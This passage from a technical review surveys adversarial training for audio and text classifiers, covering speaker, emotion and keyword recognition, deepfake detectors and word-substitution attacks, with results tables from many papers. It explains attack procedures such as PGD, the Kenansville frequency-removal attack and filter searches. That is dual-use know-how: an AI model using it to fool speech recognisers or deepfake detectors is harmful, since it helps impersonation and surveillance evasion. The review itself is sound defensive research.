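| Ordinary | 94 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
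| FGSM | 82 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz | 96 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 92 | 73 | 58 | 43 | 9 |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points and was the only defence that worked against the 100-step attack. The test set is large enough to trust the difference. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,887 test recordings for the same 251 speakers, so an accuracy of 43% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

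Random noise did not help. When Jati and colleagues added white noise of the same size to the training data, accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17% and accuracy under PGD stayed at zero. They measured only accuracy, so it is unknown which properties of a voice the PGD-trained classifier relies on.

The 9% accuracy in the last column is low, as expected, because an attack with no limit on how much noise it can add should eventually fool any classifier. Jati and colleagues instead suggest that PGD training failed here because it limited the change to each sample and not the total size of the change. The attack probably stopped searching too early on the 9% that were still classified correctly. A better measure of the defence would be how much more noise this attack needed after training.

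### Why ten steps worked better than one

A network can learn to resist FGSM without resisting PGD, as Mądry and colleagues had found with images. It resists FGSM if it correctly classifies the single point that FGSM reaches, but it may still misclassify other points within the perturbation budget.

FGSM training can also leak the label. FGSM calculates the noise from the correct label by a simple rule, so the network may learn to read the label from the noise instead of the voice. *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (Pal, Jati and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason to generate training noise without labels.

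*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found the same difference between FGSM and PGD training on images. A network trained from scratch with FGSM ended with almost no accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, while a PGD-trained network kept most of its robustness. FGSM was much more stable when training started from a pretrained network and adjusted only a small part of it.

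This explains only part of the result for speakers. A network that had merely adapted to FGSM should do well against FGSM, but this one scored 20%, below the undefended network's 25%. Its clean accuracy also dropped by 12 points, so the training seems to have gone wrong more generally.

Lipschitz regularisation instead raised clean accuracy by two points, possibly because the penalty reduced overfitting. A sufficiently low limit on the ratio would stop PGD if it held for every small change. But training applies the penalty only to the change that a single-iteration search finds, so the network could remain sensitive to other changes that a 100-step attack can find. Training also took 2,500 passes through the data instead of 30.

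### When the attack is stronger than in training

Running the attack for longer within the same budget lowered the PGD-trained classifier's score from about 48% with ten steps to 45% with 20 and 43% with 100. Each step is a fifth of the budget, so ten steps are just enough to move a sample from one limit to the other, and extra steps mainly correct earlier moves in the wrong direction. The small further loss suggests that ten steps already did most of the damage PGD could do within this budget.

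Jati and colleagues trained with a noise budget of 0.002 and tested against attacks with budgets from 0.0005 to 0.005. Accuracy generally fell as the attack budget grew, but PGD training remained the best defence at every budget. At 0.005, the noise is 2.5 times as large as in training, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from about 30 to 22 decibels.

The linear formula from the first section shows why the protection fails against larger budgets. Suppose the absolute weights add up to 2,000 and a recording has a margin of 7.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.002 can subtract 4, which leaves a margin of 3.5 and a correct answer. The loss is then only 0.03, so training does little to widen the margin further. An attacker with a budget of 0.005 can subtract 10, which makes the answer wrong.

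In one exception to the downward trend, the undefended classifier became more accurate as FGSM grew stronger, at least at first. A PGD attack could still do harm with the larger noise, so FGSM's single large step probably went past the harmful region. FGSM is therefore a weak test of robustness to larger noise.

Small perturbations are enough to fool a classifier without a defence. At 40 decibels, PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, while the recordings still scored more than 4 out of 4.5 on a standard measure of sound quality.

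### How much the training recipe matters

Pal and colleagues, from the same research group, repeated the experiment with the same speakers, network design and budget. They trained for 200 passes instead of 30, used a different optimiser and lowered the learning rate in stages. Their results were much better:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.55% | 6.03% | 0.00% |
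| FGSM | 97.64% | 57.04% | 9.59% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 97.30% | 88.78% | 75.55% |
| Hybrid | 97.68% | 90.06% | 78.84% |

PGD training again lowered clean accuracy by about two points, but it now kept about three quarters of the answers correct under attack. Accuracy was fairly stable from 10 to 100 attack steps, so the shorter attack does not explain the gap between 43% and 75%. Much of the weakness in the earlier result apparently came from how the network was trained rather than from a limit of the method. FGSM training also looks more typical here, with fair accuracy against FGSM and very little against PGD.

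The hybrid method generates training noise to simultaneously raise the usual loss, narrow the gap between the right speaker and the closest wrong one, and move the network's outputs for a whole batch away from their clean values. Training on this noise gained about three points over PGD training.

Pal and colleagues also checked for three of the warning signs of masked gradients and found none. For example, accuracy approached zero as they raised the budget towards 0.01.

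Adversarial training helped most against attackers without access to the defended network. The PGD-trained network kept its clean accuracy of 97.30% when the noise was generated on the undefended network. By contrast, PGD noise that Jati and colleagues generated on a larger network of a different design reduced their undefended classifier's accuracy to 8%.

Chen and colleagues tried to improve adversarial training by transforming each recording before classifying it. They tested 22 transformations, including smoothing and MP3 compression, and most became ineffective against adaptive attacks, which are designed to account for them. The best one groups similar short slices of the spectrum and replaces each group with its average. Adding it to PGD training raised accuracy under adaptive attack by 13.62% and made the attack require about 100 times as much computation. The grouping starts from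 random points, which makes the gradient noisy, so some of the gain may come from making harmful changes harder to find rather than reducing their number.

### Emotion recognition and environmental sounds

Two other early studies show how much the result depends on what counts as an attack and how the networks are trained.

Latif, Rana and Qadir (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, used ordinary background noise from a café, a meeting and a station. They scaled it to the noise already present in each recording, without searching for the most harmful version. The classifier had to separate positive from negative emotions in two speech collections, IEMOCAP and FAU-AIBO. At the highest noise level, its error rate rose from 43.59% to 66.87% on IEMOCAP and from 31.65% to 56.87% on FAU-AIBO.

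Latif and colleagues then added noise to between 10% and 100% of the training data. The error rate on noisy recordings fell clearly as the share rose. Random noise in training helped less. With café noise on FAU-AIBO, for example, the error fell only from 56.87% to 54.02%. They do not report how the retraining affected accuracy on clean recordings, and a possible loss there is the main reason to limit the share of altered examples.

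The experiment supports training on the noise expected in use, but it is weak evidence of protection against attackers, because the training and test noise came from the same three places and a real attacker could choose another sound. The starting error rates are also surprisingly high, since noise that wasn't optimised to fool a two-way classifier would normally push its error rate towards 50%, not well above. The results are hard to compare with those of a second defence, a network that removes the noise before classification, because that test starts from a different error rate, 68.82%, for the same café noise on FAU-AIBO.

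In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) used attacks much closer to those on speaker recognition. They trained six image networks on four kinds of spectrogram, made from two collections of everyday sounds such as sirens and barking dogs. They then ran five white-box attacks and one black-box attack on the spectrograms.

Before adversarial training, the attacks had a success score above 90%. Afterwards, the score was between 49% and 59% when the total size of the change was limited to 3. Without this limit, the attacker could again exceed 90%, but needed changes 1.4 to 2.9 times as large.

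Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 7 to 29 points. For the best network on the larger collection, accuracy fell by 26.08 points from 91.36%. The loss function may explain part of the difference from speaker recognition. Jati and colleagues gave clean and adversarial examples equal weight, whereas the formula that Alfonso Sallo and colleagues used includes only the adversarial ones.

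They used FGSM training, which had failed completely against PGD in the experiment by Jati and colleagues. Their networks were pretrained, and the image results above suggest that pretraining can make FGSM training more stable. The two experiments also used different attacks and budgets, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Developers now usually start from a large speech model pretrained on many hours of unlabelled recordings. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on four tasks at 30 decibels. They ran four attacks on each recording, with 50 steps and two restarts, and counted an answer as robust only if it survived all four. Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for Wav2Vec2 Large.

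| Task | Ordinary training | Full adversarial training | Robust model reused across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 95.2% / 5.5% | 91.0% / 82.9% | 92.3% / 67.4% |
| Speaker's intent | 94.1% / 2.7% | 90.8% / 77.5% | 91.6% / 66.7% |
| Speaker identity | 87.6% / 0.5% | 82.1% / 53.0% | 83.6% / 37.7% |
| Emotion | 67.5% / 0.8% | 62.6% / 38.7% | 64.0% / 29.6% |

Full adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by three to six points. It protects most answers on commands and intent, but the protection is much weaker for speakers and emotions. If the four emotions were equally common, a classifier that always gave the same label would be right about 25% of the time, even under attack, so 38.7% on emotions is a modest result.

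The 53.0% for speakers and the earlier 75.55% from Pal and colleagues come from different recordings, attacks and noise budgets, so the lower figure does not mean that defences have become worse. Mousavi and colleagues limit only the total size of the noise, so an attacker can concentrate it in the moments that matter most, which a limit on every sample would prevent.

The last column avoids repeating adversarial training for each task. Mousavi and colleagues first train the speech model on unlabelled speech so that an attack moves the output of each layer as little as possible. They then train a simple classifier on a mixture of these layers and widen its margins using clean examples only. An answer is safe if

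$$\lVert z(x+\delta)-z(x)\rVert_2 < m(x)$$

where z is the mixture of layers and m is the distance from z(x) to the nearest decision boundary. Reducing movement alone is not enough, because a model can achieve this by making all recordings look alike. When Mousavi and colleagues removed the term that keeps clean outputs close to the original model's, movement fell further but robust accuracy dropped by 30.3 points.

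The shared model took 18.9 hours on one graphics processor, plus 0.37 hours per task, compared with 10.7 hours per task for full adversarial training. It therefore takes less total time for two or more tasks, but its robust accuracy is about 13 points lower on average.

Testing with several attacks also made a difference. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) assumes that a model that resists PGD will also resist other gradient-based attacks. Its adversarially trained classifier of spoken Arabic reached 58.96% test accuracy and lost only a little more as PGD grew stronger. But when Mousavi and colleagues tested their reusable model on intent classification, 73.1% of answers stayed correct under an improved form of PGD, 68.3% under an attack aimed at the classifier's margins, and only 66.7% under every one of the four attacks.

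All these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, whereas randomized smoothing gives a guarantee. It classifies many copies of a recording with random noise added and returns the most common label. If that label wins clearly enough, no change with a total size below R can alter the answer:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

σ is the noise level, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that receive the label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, obtained correct answers with some guarantee for 92.1% of spoken commands and 65.5% of environmental sounds. At the highest noise level they tried, the median guarantee covered changes at about 66 decibels for commands and 73 for environmental sounds.

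A change at 66 decibels is about 60 times smaller than one at 30, so 92.1% is not a better result than the 82.9% for commands in the table. But the guarantees could probably be larger. The median R is the highest value that 10,000 noisy copies can establish, so all the copies received the same label for at least half of the recordings. Louder noise might extend the guarantees until the classifier began to make more mistakes.

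## Keyword and deepfake detection: attacks of a kind not trained on

The speaker recognisers above were trained to withstand small amounts of added noise, and the attackers in the main tests also added noise. But an attacker can instead filter a recording, change its pitch or remove its quietest parts. Such changes can alter the recording by many times more than a small noise limit allows and still leave the words clear to a listener.

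### Removing the quiet parts of speech

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, designed an attack to help people evade automatic phone surveillance. Later papers call it Kenansville, after a town in Florida whose name a recogniser returned for the altered words "no evil". The attack has four steps:

1. Split the recording into its frequencies with a discrete Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each one.
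2. Remove every frequency weaker than a threshold.
3. Rebuild the sound from the remaining frequencies and send it to the recogniser.
4. Raise the threshold if the answer is still right and lower it if the answer is wrong, then repeat, up to 15 times.

The attacker needs only the recogniser's answer. People could still understand most of the altered speech. In a test with 61 listeners, mean accuracy was 98% on ordinary recordings and 90% on altered ones. The p-value for this difference was 0.024. Abdullah and colleagues treat it as not significant because they had set a strict limit of p < 0.01, but the attack may still make speech somewhat harder to follow.

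They conclude that recognisers have learned to depend on quiet components of speech that people ignore. If so, training on recordings without these components should reduce the dependence. To test this, they trained six copies of a recogniser for ten keywords. They trained one copy on ordinary recordings and the other five on recordings from which they had removed all frequencies weaker than a set percentage of the strongest one.

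| Frequencies removed from the training recordings | Distance below the strongest frequency | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.0% |
| Weaker than 2% of the strongest | 34 dB | 78.6% |
| Weaker than 4% | 28 dB | 70.2% |
| Weaker than 8% | 22 dB | 57.2% |
| Weaker than 16% | 16 dB | 47.4% |
| Weaker than 32% | 10 dB | 37.8% |

The attack had to distort the sound more to cause errors in the retrained copies. Abdullah and colleagues call this improvement slight and the loss of accuracy on clean audio significant.

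They also warn against taking the result as strong evidence that adversarial training works as a defence. They counted an attack as a failure if it distorted the sound more than GSM, the compression used in older mobile networks. People can often understand speech with more distortion than that, so some attacks counted as failures may have succeeded. The test was also small, with 20 recordings per keyword, and did not vary the models' settings.

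The experiment is also weak evidence that such training fails, for other reasons. The copies seem to have been retrained on altered recordings instead of ordinary ones, not on both. This mismatch with ordinary speech could explain much of the 47-point loss, and mixing both kinds of recording might have avoided it. The highest threshold may also have removed quiet consonants, and losing a consonant can turn one word into another. Each copy was trained with one fixed threshold instead of the repeated search used in standard adversarial training.

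Chen and colleagues later tested the same attack, Kenansville, on speaker recognition. Training with ten-step PGD improved accuracy against all their other attacks but not against Kenansville. They then added Kenansville examples to the training data and described the result as "not promising". A lack of Kenansville examples was therefore not the only obstacle, at least with their training method.

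Other kinds of training may give partial protection. Google offered one speech recogniser for clean audio and another, trained on noisy recordings, for phone calls. Abdullah and colleagues found the phone version harder to fool and described its training as a rudimentary form of adversarial training. With enough distortion, the attack still succeeded on at least 85% of words against every recogniser tested.

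### Can training separate sounds that look alike to the classifier?

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) argue that adversarial training may be unable to stop this kind of attack at all. Many speech classifiers first convert a recording into a short list of numbers, the feature vector, using a calculation that training does not change. A common version measures the strength of each frequency, groups the frequencies roughly as the human ear does, takes logarithms and keeps only the components that carry most of the information. This discards some of the original sound, so different recordings can have similar vectors.

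Suppose that two recordings a and b have exactly the same vector. If φ is the fixed calculation and g is the part of the classifier that learns, then

$$\varphi(a)=\varphi(b)\;\Rightarrow\; g(\varphi(a))=g(\varphi(b))$$

for every possible g. If a and b have different correct labels, the classifier must get one of them wrong, however long it trains. For example, suppose that 60 ordinary recordings of "yes" and 40 altered recordings of "no" share one vector. The classifier can get at most 60 of the 100 right. To recognise the altered "no", it would have to misclassify all the ordinary "yes" recordings. Adversarial training could then lower clean accuracy, and an attacker who found another shared vector could cancel any gain in robustness.

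The argument depends on three premises:

- Training does not change the feature extraction.
- The attack gives recordings with different correct labels the same vector, or vectors so close that no classifier could reliably tell them apart. Merely similar vectors are not enough, because a network can learn to separate them if they differ consistently.
- The classifier has no other information that could distinguish the recordings, such as the surrounding words.

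The second premise fits some attacks much better than others. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes sounds that people hear as noise but recognisers accept as spoken commands. The attack relies on different recordings having similar feature vectors, and it fooled all twelve systems tested. The command and the noise look alike to the classifier, although it should accept one and reject the other.

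Kenansville, by contrast, changes the classifier's answer, so the altered recording must have a different vector from the original. The argument would apply only if the new vector matched that of another word or speaker, which a wrong answer alone does not show. The survey cites the keyword experiment as evidence that accuracy can fall without any gain in robustness, but that experiment found a small gain.

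One could test the second premise directly by training a new classifier to distinguish the feature vectors of altered recordings with one label from those of ordinary recordings with another. If the classifier succeeded on recordings it had not seen, the argument would fail for that attack. It would also count against the argument if retraining clearly raised robust accuracy, measured with a new search, without lowering clean accuracy.

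Later results suggest that the weakness varies between systems. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) reports that Kenansville had little effect on newer speech recognisers at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 decibels, and that the changes were easy to hear at lower ratios. The recordings were clearer than those in the original study, which may explain part of the difference. *Attacks as Defenses* (2022) cites the original study as proof that Kenansville withstands adversarial training, a stronger claim than Abdullah and colleagues made. But in the later paper's own test, the attack needed significantly more distortion to fool a recogniser whose owner had analysed how the attack works.

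According to the survey, redesigning the feature extraction is unlikely to solve the problem, because the existing calculations took decades to develop and give high accuracy. Since then, many developers have switched to models such as wav2vec, which learn their features from the waveform. Those features did not take decades to develop, so the argument does not rule out a benefit from retraining these models.

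### Retraining a deepfake detector on one change at a time

Deepfake detectors classify recordings as real or computer-generated speech. In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tested them against 17 simple alterations, including background music, echo, autotune and changes of speed. Every detector they tested had weaknesses. One commercial system correctly labelled all the real recordings from ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection, but only 14% of them after a change of speed.

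These alterations are often easy to hear. Müller and colleagues argue that this need not stop an attacker, who could blame the poor sound quality on a hidden microphone. *DeePen* keeps each recording's original label after altering it. That label is less clearly right for real speech than for fakes, since an autotuned recording has been digitally altered even if the speaker is genuine.

Müller and colleagues retrained a wav2vec 2.0-based detector on one alteration at a time and then tested it on all 17. The table below shows some of their results for ASVspoof 2019. The first row gives the detector's accuracy before retraining, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

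| Retrained on | Gaussian noise | Autotune | Echo | High-pass filter | Pitch shift | Time stretch | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accuracy) | 74.7% | 66.7% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 55.0% | 51.5% | 99.4% |
| Gaussian noise | +21.6 | −2.7 | +0.1 | +8.8 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Autotune | 0.0 | +26.9 | +1.1 | +3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Echo | +5.0 | +1.9 | +32.6 | +4.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
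| High-pass filter | +6.0 | +3.4 | 0.0 | +36.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pitch shift | +2.1 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +5.4 | +23.1 | +29.1 | 0.0 |
| Time stretch | +2.1 | −0.7 | +6.0 | +5.8 | +24.1 | +33.7 | −0.3 |
| All 17 alterations | +21.4 | +28.9 | +33.7 | +34.9 | +25.2 | +33.0 | −0.3 |

Each figure is an average over five trained copies of the detector, tested on about 100 real and 100 fake recordings, so differences of one or two points mean little.

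For most of the 17 test alterations, training on that same alteration gave the largest gain. Some gains carried over to related alterations. For example, training on everyday background noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 15.5 points. But only training on time stretch improved accuracy on pitch-shifted recordings, and training on noise did not help with changes of speed.

Training on pitch shift protected the detector against time stretch, and vice versa, almost as well as training on the same attack did. Müller and colleagues think this is because stretching a recording also changes its pitch, and the detector relies mainly on pitch. However, they used a library whose time-stretch function is designed to leave pitch unchanged. Its pitch-shift function stretches the recording in the same way and then resamples it to restore the original length. The detector may therefore have learned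 to ignore traces of this shared processing rather than changes in pitch.

Training on one alteration could also make the detector less accurate on another. The clearest cases come from MLAAD, a newer collection of fake speech in many languages. Before retraining, the detector's accuracy on autotuned MLAAD recordings was 80.5%. It fell by 14.3 points after training on Gaussian noise, and 14 of the 16 alterations other than autotune lowered it. In ASVspoof 2019, training on background music lowered accuracy on autotuned recordings by 4.9 points, and all the new errors were real recordings that the detector now called fake.

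#### The effect on real and fake recordings

Training on all 17 alterations raised average accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 from 82.0% to 94.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by only 0.3 points. Unlike the keyword recogniser, this detector was also trained on unaltered recordings, which probably helped it stay accurate on them.

However, the kind of error also shifted, which the averages do not show. The next table gives the shares of real and fake recordings that the detector labelled correctly before and after training on all 17 alterations. The shares for fakes are calculated from the overall accuracy and the results for real recordings.

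| Test alteration | Real, before | Real, after | Fake, before | Fake, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 20% | 97% | 100% | 90% |
| High-pass filter | 2% | 97% | 100% | 74% |
| Pitch shift | 11% | 95% | 99% | 65% |
| Time stretch | 3% | 95% | 100% | 74% |

Before retraining, the detector called nearly every pitch-shifted recording fake, so it caught the fakes but rejected most of the real speech. Retraining largely stopped it from rejecting real speech, but about a third of pitch-shifted fakes then passed as real. The retrained detector is still more useful overall, since the original could hardly tell real from fake in these recordings. But although its accuracy is higher, it is much easier to fool with a pitch-shifted fake.

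#### Choosing which alterations to train on

Müller and colleagues also looked for a smaller set of alterations to train on. They kept an alteration if it gave the best protection against at least one test alteration and raised accuracy against that one by at least five points. Training on the nine they kept raised average accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with 12.9 for all 17.

The nine included time stretch but not pitch shift, yet accuracy on pitch-shifted recordings rose by 23.9 points. They also excluded the low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, and accuracy on low-pass-filtered recordings did not improve. Training on all 17 had raised it by 3.4 points. The comparison slightly favours the smaller set, because Müller and colleagues appear to have chosen and tested it on the same recordings.

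The settings of each alteration, such as the length of an echo, were random. An attacker could try many settings and keep the most harmful, or combine several alterations. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system that searches for such combinations automatically and uses them to retrain a commercial detector at Resemble AI. The paper reports that certain combinations reliably changed the detector's classification while the speech stayed intelligible. The account comes from the detector's developer, so an independent test of the retrained version would be useful.

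The source of the fake speech matters too. *FoeGlass* (2026) tested detectors on fakes chosen to escape detection. Detectors trained on ASVspoof5, a collection that includes speech from the VITS generator, resisted new attacks made with VITS relatively well. Attacks designed for one detector also often worked on others.

### Training against several attacks at once

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (Kawa, Plata and Syga, 2022) describes an earlier defence that trained deepfake detectors on three noise attacks, each at three strengths: FGSM, a version of PGD that limits the total size of the noise, and FAB, which looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary.

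Their method concentrates on the attacks that the detector currently finds hardest. It keeps a weight for each attack and one for unaltered recordings, and uses the weights as probabilities when choosing what to train on next. After training on option i with loss Lᵢ, it updates that option's weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{5}\min(L_i,1)+\tfrac{4}{5}\,w_i$$

It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and averages them with fixed shares that give one third to unaltered recordings. This keeps a single difficult attack from taking over the training.

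Kawa and colleagues measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector wrongly accepts the same share of fakes as it wrongly rejects of real recordings. A detector that guesses has a rate of 50%, and a higher rate means that it tends to rank fakes as more genuine than real speech. The results for their main detector, LCNN, were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
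| Unaltered recordings | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| White-box attacks, average | 78.7% | 12.5% |
| Attacks transferred from SpecRNet, average | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Attacks transferred from RawNet3, average | 5.7% | 9.6% |

The defence was very effective against white-box attacks, but it almost quadrupled the error rate on unaltered recordings. Attacks transferred from RawNet3 had done little harm to the original detector, so against them the higher error rate outweighed the added protection. If most attackers could use only such weak transferred attacks, the original detector would be the better choice.

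Kawa and colleagues tested their detector only against the three types of attack used in training. They conclude that their method generalises well, but the experiment does not show how the detector would respond to an echo or a filter. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for attackers and defenders who use different models or data, found that adversarial training helped less when the data changed, and in some cases made detectors less robust. Training on more varied attacks helped, including against some attacks absent from training.

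*SHIELD* (2025) summarises F-SAT, which concentrates adversarial training on high frequencies because attackers often exploit them. The method reportedly improved detection of both clean and attacked recordings. It might be less useful against attacks that change other frequencies, such as a high-pass filter, which removes low ones.

### Searching for the most harmful filter

Music, echo and filters can be part of adversarial training in the strict sense if the developer searches for the version of each that the classifier handles worst. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) presents such a search for filters that imitate how a microphone or a room makes some frequencies louder and others quieter.

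The attack works on a spectrogram and multiplies each frequency band i by one number, its gain hᵢ, which stays the same throughout the recording. A gain of 1 changes nothing. The budget ε limits every gain to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so with ε = 0.5 the attacker can reduce a band to half its value or raise it to one and a half times. The search starts with all gains at 1 and repeats this step:

$$h_i \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\Big(h_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}},\;1-\varepsilon,\;1+\varepsilon\Big)$$

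The sum combines the gradients of the loss L for band i across all time frames j, and α is the step size. This is PGD, but it adjusts only 128 gains for one of the two models tested and 64 for the other, whereas an attacker who adds noise can change every point of the recording separately.

Even so, both models lost much of their accuracy on everyday sounds, spoken commands and musical instruments. Their ordinary training had included SpecAugment, a standard method that hides random parts of the spectrogram, and random changes in volume, but these did not protect them from filters chosen to cause errors. The search also found more harmful filters than random sampling did in five of the six combinations of model and data.

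Dettmer and colleagues then trained one of the models on filters with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. Accuracy under attack was much higher than before, even for models trained with small budgets, but it fell when the attack budget was larger than the training budget. Larger training budgets also slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered sounds. On the two larger collections, adversarial training took up to ten times as long as ordinary training.

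The search probably underestimates how much harm a filter can do. With ε = 1, the attacker can set every gain to zero and erase the whole spectrogram, which would leave any classifier guessing. Neither the gradient search nor random sampling found this filter reliably. One reason may be that the update rule, as written above, is not the exact gradient for the gains. The exact version would multiply each term in the sum by the original sound in that frame:

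$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}=\sum_j x^{0}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

Here x⁰ is the original spectrogram and x is the filtered one. If a frame contains no sound in a band, changing the band's gain does not affect that frame, but the simpler rule still counts it. A search with the exact gradient might find more damaging filters, so any future test of this defence should include one.

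Dettmer and colleagues trained and tested on filters, so it is unknown whether their models would also resist added noise. The *DeePen* results suggest that they might. Training on random equaliser settings, which, like filters, change the balance of frequencies, raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 8.9 points on ASVspoof 2019. On MLAAD, the gain was only 4.0 points, and accuracy on autotuned recordings fell by 14.1 points.

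## Text classifiers and word substitution

An attacker can adjust a filter a little at a time, but to change a text they have to try whole words and run the classifier on each attempt. To deal with this, some developers search among the numbers that represent words inside the classifier, where small steps are possible. Others search among real words and try to make the search faster.

### Why the search is slow

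If a text has n words and each has m possible replacements, an attacker can write this many versions of it:

$$(m+1)^n$$

The extra 1 counts the option of leaving a word unchanged. A 20-word sentence with 20 replacements per word has about 2.8 × 10²⁶ versions. Even if the attacker changes at most two words, there are 76,401 versions.

Attackers therefore use greedy searches. TextFooler, a widely used attack, deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. For a long review, this step alone can take hundreds of runs of the classifier. TextFooler then replaces words, starting with the most influential, and uses a second neural network to check that each new version still means roughly the same as the original.

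Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, note that some searches need tens of thousands of runs to produce one adversarial example. The network that checks meaning can take up to 9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which leaves too little room to train the classifier on the same processor. These demands make it impractical to run a new search before every update, as is done in training on images.

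### Changing the numbers behind the words

A neural network starts by looking up each word in a table of embeddings, which gives every word its own list of a few hundred numbers. These numbers can change by any amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used this to bring adversarial training to text. They join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s and add a perturbation r:

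$$r = -\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s \log p(y\mid s)$$

Here p(y | s) is the probability of the correct label y. The vector g points towards higher probability, so r, which has total size ε, moves the embeddings the other way. Like FGSM, computing r takes one gradient calculation. Training then minimises the loss on the original embeddings plus the loss on the perturbed ones.

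A network could get round this by learning embeddings so large that a change of size ε has little effect. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one.

They also tried virtual adversarial training, which looks for the change that moves the classifier's probabilities furthest from their current values. It needs no correct label, so it can also use unlabelled texts.

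On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, adversarial training lowered the error rate on unaltered reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%. Virtual adversarial training, which also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, lowered it to 5.91%. Random noise of the same size lowered the error rate less, to 7.20% without the unlabelled reviews and 6.78% with them.

On Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short extracts from film reviews, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 17.9% to 16.8%, but virtual adversarial training on its own raised it to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled texts outweighed the few labelled ones, so training did more to make the network's answers stable than to make them correct.

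Adversarial training also rearranged the embeddings. "Good" and "bad" appear in the same kinds of sentence, so a network that has learned general patterns of language gives them similar embeddings. "Bad" was at first the third-nearest neighbour of "good", so a small change to an embedding could turn praise into criticism. Training moved the two words apart until "bad" was the 19th-nearest.

These improvements were all measured on unaltered text. Miyato and colleagues state that they do not intend the method as a defence, because a perturbed embedding does not match any real word and an attacker presumably cannot access the embeddings.

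#### Why this may not stop a word swap

Their numbers allow a rough estimate of how far apart real words are. On IMDB, each embedding has 256 coordinates. If each coordinate has a variance of one, a typical embedding has a length of about 16. After training, the nearest neighbour of "great" was at a cosine distance of 0.159, a measure of the angle between two vectors. For two vectors of length 16, this corresponds to a straight-line distance of

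$$16\sqrt{2\times 0.159}\approx 9.0$$

A perturbation budget of 5 for the whole review worked well in training. By this estimate, a perturbation of that size could not move even one word's embedding as far as its nearest neighbour. The estimate is approximate because embeddings differ in length, but a real word substitution probably lies well outside the perturbation set.

A larger budget would reach other words, but it would also include many more points that match no word. A search over embeddings can shift every word slightly in any direction, whereas an attacker replaces a few words, which moves each of their embeddings much further, to that of another word. Training against the small shifts may use up the network's capacity on changes that nobody can type and leave it vulnerable to word substitutions. Some later methods, such as ASCC, search only the region spanned by a word and its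 synonyms, so they need a list of synonyms in advance.

### How A2T trains on real substitutions

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), uses real words and reduces the cost of finding them. It first trains the classifier on unaltered texts for one pass through the data. Three adversarial passes follow, and before each one A2T attacks a share of the training texts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding, and rank the words by the size of their gradients. This takes one run forwards and one backwards through the classifier, however long the text is.
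2. Take the highest-ranked word and look up its 20 nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings built to place synonyms close together.
3. Discard any replacement that is a different part of speech or too far from the original word. Also discard it if DistilBERT, a small language model, finds that the new text is no longer similar enough to the original.
4. Run the classifier on the remaining versions to find one that lowers its confidence in the correct label.
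5. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise, move on to the next word, up to 10% of the words in the text and 200 runs of the classifier.
6. Add the successful examples to the training data with their original labels, and give the clean and adversarial losses equal weight.

If the search fails on a text, A2T skips it and attacks another. A2T generates new examples before each pass, so they become less outdated than those in the dementia experiment. Attacking a larger share of the training texts did not always make the classifier more robust.

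Gradient ranking saves the most time. In a speed test, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds on its own and 8,760 with gradient ranking. The complete A2T attack took 5,988 seconds, about a third of the original time.

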